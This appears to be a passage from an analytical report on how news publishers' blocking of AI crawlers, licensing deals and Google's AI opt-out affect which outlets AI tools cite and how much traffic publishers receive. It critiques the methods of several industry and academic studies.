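The *Guardian*, which OpenAI pays for the use of its journalism in ChatGPT, was ChatGPT's most cited news source. IPPR raises the possibility that such deals affect which outlets people see. The concern is reasonable, but the *Guardian* was also the top source in Gemini, which its OpenAI contract doesn't cover, and Reuters came second in ChatGPT without an OpenAI licence.

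The *Guardian* has advantages besides its licence. Its articles are free to read, and it covers most of the subjects in the queries. Its largest British rival, the BBC, was also absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. To isolate the licence's effect, an auditor would need to compare the change in the *Guardian*'s share of ChatGPT's answers after the deal with the change in its share of Gemini's answers over the same period.

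### BuzzStream's 70%

BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, which is presented as busting a myth, reached a much less favourable conclusion about blocking. It reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations in its data came from sites that block the bots ChatGPT uses to retrieve pages, and 95% came from sites that block GPTBot, the training crawler.

BuzzStream's study draws on 4 million citations from 3,600 prompts across ten industries, but its 70% figure comes from far fewer citations. BuzzStream counted 3,913 citations of sites that block ChatGPT-User and gives their share as 69.7%, so the total must be about 5,600. It didn't publish a baseline from ordinary search or a citation rate for sites that don't block.

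Tobitt reported that 24 of the fifty biggest news sites permitted ChatGPT-User, which leaves 26 that didn't. If BuzzStream used the same fifty sites, those that blocked the fetcher averaged about 150 citations each and the others about 71. This is probably because the best-known news sites are both more inclined to block and more often cited, not because blocking doubles a site's citations.

The study also confuses two percentages. The text gives 70.6% as the share of sites blocking ChatGPT-User that still appear in citations, but a table gives it as the share of cited sites that block ChatGPT-User. The study's percentages for OpenAI's three bots all match whole numbers out of 17, which suggests that BuzzStream looked at 17 cited sites, 12 of which blocked ChatGPT-User. If 26 sites blocked it in all, only 46% of them were cited.

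The row for Google has a separate problem. BuzzStream counts 5,362 citations from sites that block Google-Extended, the same number as for GPTBot. Yet Yahoo alone, which also blocks Google-Extended, has almost 30,000 citations in the full data.

### Why blocked sites still get cited

One explanation BuzzStream considers is that AI companies collected the pages before publishers blocked them. BuzzStream doubts this because only 15% of the cited publications in its data date from before ChatGPT, and about 30% from before AI Overviews. These figures make old copies unlikely as the main cause, but BuzzStream should have compared each article's date with the date its own publisher introduced the block, rather than with the launch of these products.

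The text may instead have come through a third party. BuzzStream found that about 70% of the sites also blocked the crawler for Common Crawl, the public web archive. The text could still have come from another supplier, such as Microsoft, whose Bing crawler hardly any publishers block.

BuzzStream also suggests that the tools may be using only the titles, URLs and snippets in search results, without requesting the page. This explanation best fits the research agents' logs and OpenAI's warning about bare links to blocked sites. It would also explain why readers sometimes follow a link and can't find the claim.

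A citation produced from a snippet looks the same as one produced by a forbidden visit, so BuzzStream's study can't confirm reports of AI companies circumventing robots.txt, although BuzzStream writes that it does. TollBit's server data does show that many bots request disallowed pages. To tell the two kinds of citation apart, an auditor could ask about a fact from deep in the article, after checking that no search engine displays it in a snippet, and then look for a visit in the publisher's log.

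Licensing is another explanation, but BuzzStream's figures don't separate it out. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers and still supply OpenAI with articles under contract. All of ChatGPT's links to that publisher would then count towards the 70%.

### Goodie's results for each AI company

*The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026), a larger study, suggests that the effect of a block depends on which company makes the AI tool. Goodie, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in AI answers, recorded 31 million citations from eleven AI products between October 2025 and July 2026. In July it also checked the robots.txt files of 105 British and American news publishers.

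The *New York Times*, which refuses all thirteen of the major AI visitors Goodie checked, provides the clearest example.

| Tool | Citations of nytimes.com | Control available to the publisher during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 37,642 | None; xAI documents no crawler |
| AI Overviews | 8,007 | None separate from Google Search for most of the period |
| Perplexity | 4,303 | Named bots, though compliance is disputed |
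| DeepSeek | 4,214 | None that works, according to Goodie |
| Copilot | 971 | Tags inside pages |
| Claude | 1 | Named bots |
| ChatGPT | 0 | Named bots |
| Gemini | 0 | Google-Extended |

Goodie doesn't report how many answers it collected from each tool, so Grok's total isn't directly comparable with Copilot's. The zeros are more informative, since ChatGPT produced about 59,000 of the roughly 495,000 news citations in the sample (11.9%) and none of them went to the *Times*.

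However, ChatGPT might have left out the *Times* because the paper is suing OpenAI, even if robots.txt had allowed it in. OpenAI's Atlas browser seemed to avoid the paper for that reason. Gemini and Claude are better evidence for the effect of the block, since that lawsuit gives Google and Anthropic no reason to avoid the *Times*. Perplexity cited the paper thousands of times, even though the *Times* is suing it too.

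Goodie's data also shows that a licence can get around a block. The Associated Press (AP) blocks every OpenAI crawler but has had a licensing deal with the company since July 2023. ChatGPT accounts for 80% of AP's citations, nearly seven times its share of all news citations. A study that averaged AP with the *Times*, which also blocks ChatGPT, would not describe either publisher accurately.

This explains much of the difference between the two studies. BuzzStream pooled all the blocking sites, including any with licences, while Goodie's most striking result concerns one publisher with no OpenAI deal and an active lawsuit. Goodie's main finding, that blocking works only against companies that honour it, is more plausible than BuzzStream's claim that blocking makes no difference. But Goodie's summary doesn't give a citation rate for all unlicensed publishers that block, which would test the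 finding properly.

Neither firm set out to study questions about the news. Goodie monitors brands, and less than 2% of the citations it recorded went to news sites. In a separate benchmark that Goodie built from neutrally sampled prompts, *Forbes* received a third of the news citations, largely because AI tools cite its rankings and product comparisons. The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The *Times* received about 12% of news citations in the main sample, but in the benchmark it ranked below the *Wall Street Journal*, which received 6.1%.

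Goodie also checked robots.txt only at the end of a ten-month period, during which publishers changed their rules. It attributes Reuters's second place in the benchmark partly to open access, although Reuters had begun refusing bots by default in the spring.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their conclusions. BuzzStream's customers seek coverage on news sites and want to hear that blocked sites still reach AI users. Goodie advises publishers to measure their share of citations before negotiating a licence, and it sells a similar service.

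### Which sources fill the gap

If reputable publishers block AI tools, less reliable sites may replace them as sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

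The gap between the reputable sites and the misinformation sites has grown quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of the reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. The rate for misinformation sites stayed below 10% throughout.

The paper's counts give a rough estimate of how blocking changes the supply of available sites. Misinformation sites made up 17% of working sites in the sample and 31% of those that refused no AI crawler. A tool would face the 31% share if every block applied to it and it obeyed them all, so the share for any real tool should be lower. The sample also doesn't reflect the web as a whole, and search engines don't choose sites at random.

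The sources AI tools cite may differ from those they can read. IPPR's results suggest that ChatGPT mostly used other established outlets when the BBC was missing. The *Guardian* was its top news source, followed by Reuters, the *Independent* and the *Financial Times*. Across the four tools, 23% of links went to government websites. Wikipedia was the most cited substitute in Suzgun and colleagues' BBC-based test.

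These were mainly questions about prominent news, which many reputable outlets cover. The risk is probably greater for a subject that one newspaper has investigated and several misinformation sites have written about. An auditor could ask about such subjects and count the links to misinformation sites in answers from tools that obey the newspaper's block and from tools that don't.

### Effects on publishers' traffic

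Blocking may also affect how many people visit a publisher's own site. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studies this using difference-in-differences, comparing each publisher that began blocking with publishers that had not yet blocked or never did. About three-quarters of the top publishers in the study began blocking, at various times from mid-2023.

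Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, according to estimates from the traffic services SimilarWeb and Semrush. For the average newspaper in the main sample of thirty, that would be nearly 3 million visits a week. Because those services might count some bots as visitors, Zhao and Berman also used a panel that records the browsing of US households. The panel showed a similar fall, but the estimate was less precise, so the loss of human readers is less certain. ElBermawy's summary overstates that certainty by presenting the decline as one that showed up in human browsing.

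The size of the effect is surprising because, as Zhao and Berman acknowledge, few readers came to news sites from chatbots at the time. They think the more likely explanation is that chatbots stopped mentioning the publishers and people then visited them less often. But six weeks seems a short time for that to reduce a newspaper's visits by 7%. Publishers might also have started blocking just when they expected traffic to fall, or tightened their paywalls at the same time, and the method can't fully rule out either.

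The results are also old, because the main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews and before ChatGPT had its search feature. Many publishers have since lost traffic whether or not they block crawlers. Page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across sites measured by the analytics company Chartbeat, according to TheWrap's *AI Is Paying for News, but at What Price?*. A publisher that started blocking during that year and looked only at its own figures could easily have mistaken this wider decline for an effect of the block.

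### Allowlists and server-side paywalls

Publishers that want a stricter block can use an allowlist, which admits only approved bots. *The Atlantic* adopted one in late 2025, and the magazine publisher People Inc. did so in early 2026. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Reuters and *Time* followed in the spring. *Time* allows about 70 bots. When People Inc. switched from a blocklist to an allowlist, the number of bots it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

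An allowlist excludes new and obscure bots a publisher wouldn't know to name. Reuters applies its list through robots.txt, which bots can ignore, but it also uses server-level enforcement. Reuters executives say they aim to make scraping harder and prompt AI companies to negotiate. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. said blocking adds two seconds to most scrapers' visits and forces some to pay for other means of access.

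The evidence that blocking works comes mostly from the publishers themselves. Reuters said its traffic had not declined and that lower server costs nearly covered the price of its bot-blocking service, but it had made the change only recently and had no comparison group. People Inc. briefly broke its email syndication by mistakenly blocking the programs that check links before the emails go out.

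Auditors shouldn't treat every publisher with an allowlist as closed to AI bots. Reuters still admits ChatGPT's user-triggered fetcher. The *Wall Street Journal* blocks all bots by default but allows GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to ElBermawy. This might explain why earlier surveys disagreed about whether the *Journal* blocked OpenAI.

A server-side paywall is a stronger barrier to an article's text, but AI tools can still draw on other outlets' coverage, as they did in the McGill audit. It therefore protects an analysis or a long investigation better than breaking news.

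### Licences

A licence gives a publisher both payment and some say over how an AI company uses its articles. The Tow Center has tracked these deals, along with lawsuits and grants, since December 2025. Press Gazette reports that OpenAI has signed about twenty deals with publishers and faces about as many lawsuits.

The tracker is useful for the access record because a publisher can have different relationships with different AI companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*, published on October 29, 2026, notes that a publisher may sue one AI company, license its work to another and accept a grant from a third. That month, USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, a group of Canadian news organisations sued Anthropic, and Google extended its paid AI programme to more than 400 publications.

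Signing a deal with an AI company doesn't guarantee citations. Axel Springer's agreement with OpenAI covers two of its publications, *Business Insider* and *Politico*, but in Goodie's benchmark *Business Insider* ranked third among news sites and *Politico*'s share rounded to zero. The benchmark covers several tools and mostly commercial subjects, which may suit *Business Insider* better. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, which is also covered by a deal, scored poorly in the Tow Center's 2025 test.

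The terms of deals between news publishers and AI companies are often secret. CNN joined Google's programme in October 2026, but neither company disclosed the price, the products involved or whether Google may train models on CNN's reporting. An auditor who knows only that a deal exists can't tell whether a particular tool has access to the articles.

### The opt-out from Google's AI search features

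Publishers were unwilling to leave Google Search just to avoid AI Overviews. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* gave Google's main crawler at least some access, although 33 fully blocked Google-Extended.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the separate opt-out on June 3, 2026, through its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must also credit publishers clearly and let them opt out of having their content used to fine-tune models, according to LBC's *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*.

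Few publishers seem to have used the new control, which applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Google's Discover news feed all at once. In November, one publishing executive told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" until Google released figures on clicks (*As publishers await click data, Google’s AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*). Some publishers also expect sites that opt out to lose their place in the carousel of top stories inside AI Overviews.

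Google released the click figures worldwide on December 1, two days before the CMA's deadline. It said half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day get a higher click rate there than from search overall, according to Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*. A click rate doesn't measure how many more people would have visited those sites if Google had shown no AI answer. IPPR says people are almost half as likely to click on a news link when an overview is present.

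A publisher that wants to measure the effect of opting out should save its figures from Google's AI report beforehand, because the report may disappear for sites that have opted out. It should also track its total visits from Google, since extra clicks on ordinary results may partly offset the clicks lost from AI answers.

A much better test should be possible once Google lets publishers exclude individual pages from its AI features, which it must do by March 3, 2027. A newspaper could then exclude a random half of its new articles and compare their traffic with that of the rest. Random selection would remove the main weakness of the existing studies, in which publishers chose whether to block. The newspaper would have to keep articles on the same story in the same group, or Google could cite an available article in place of an excluded one.
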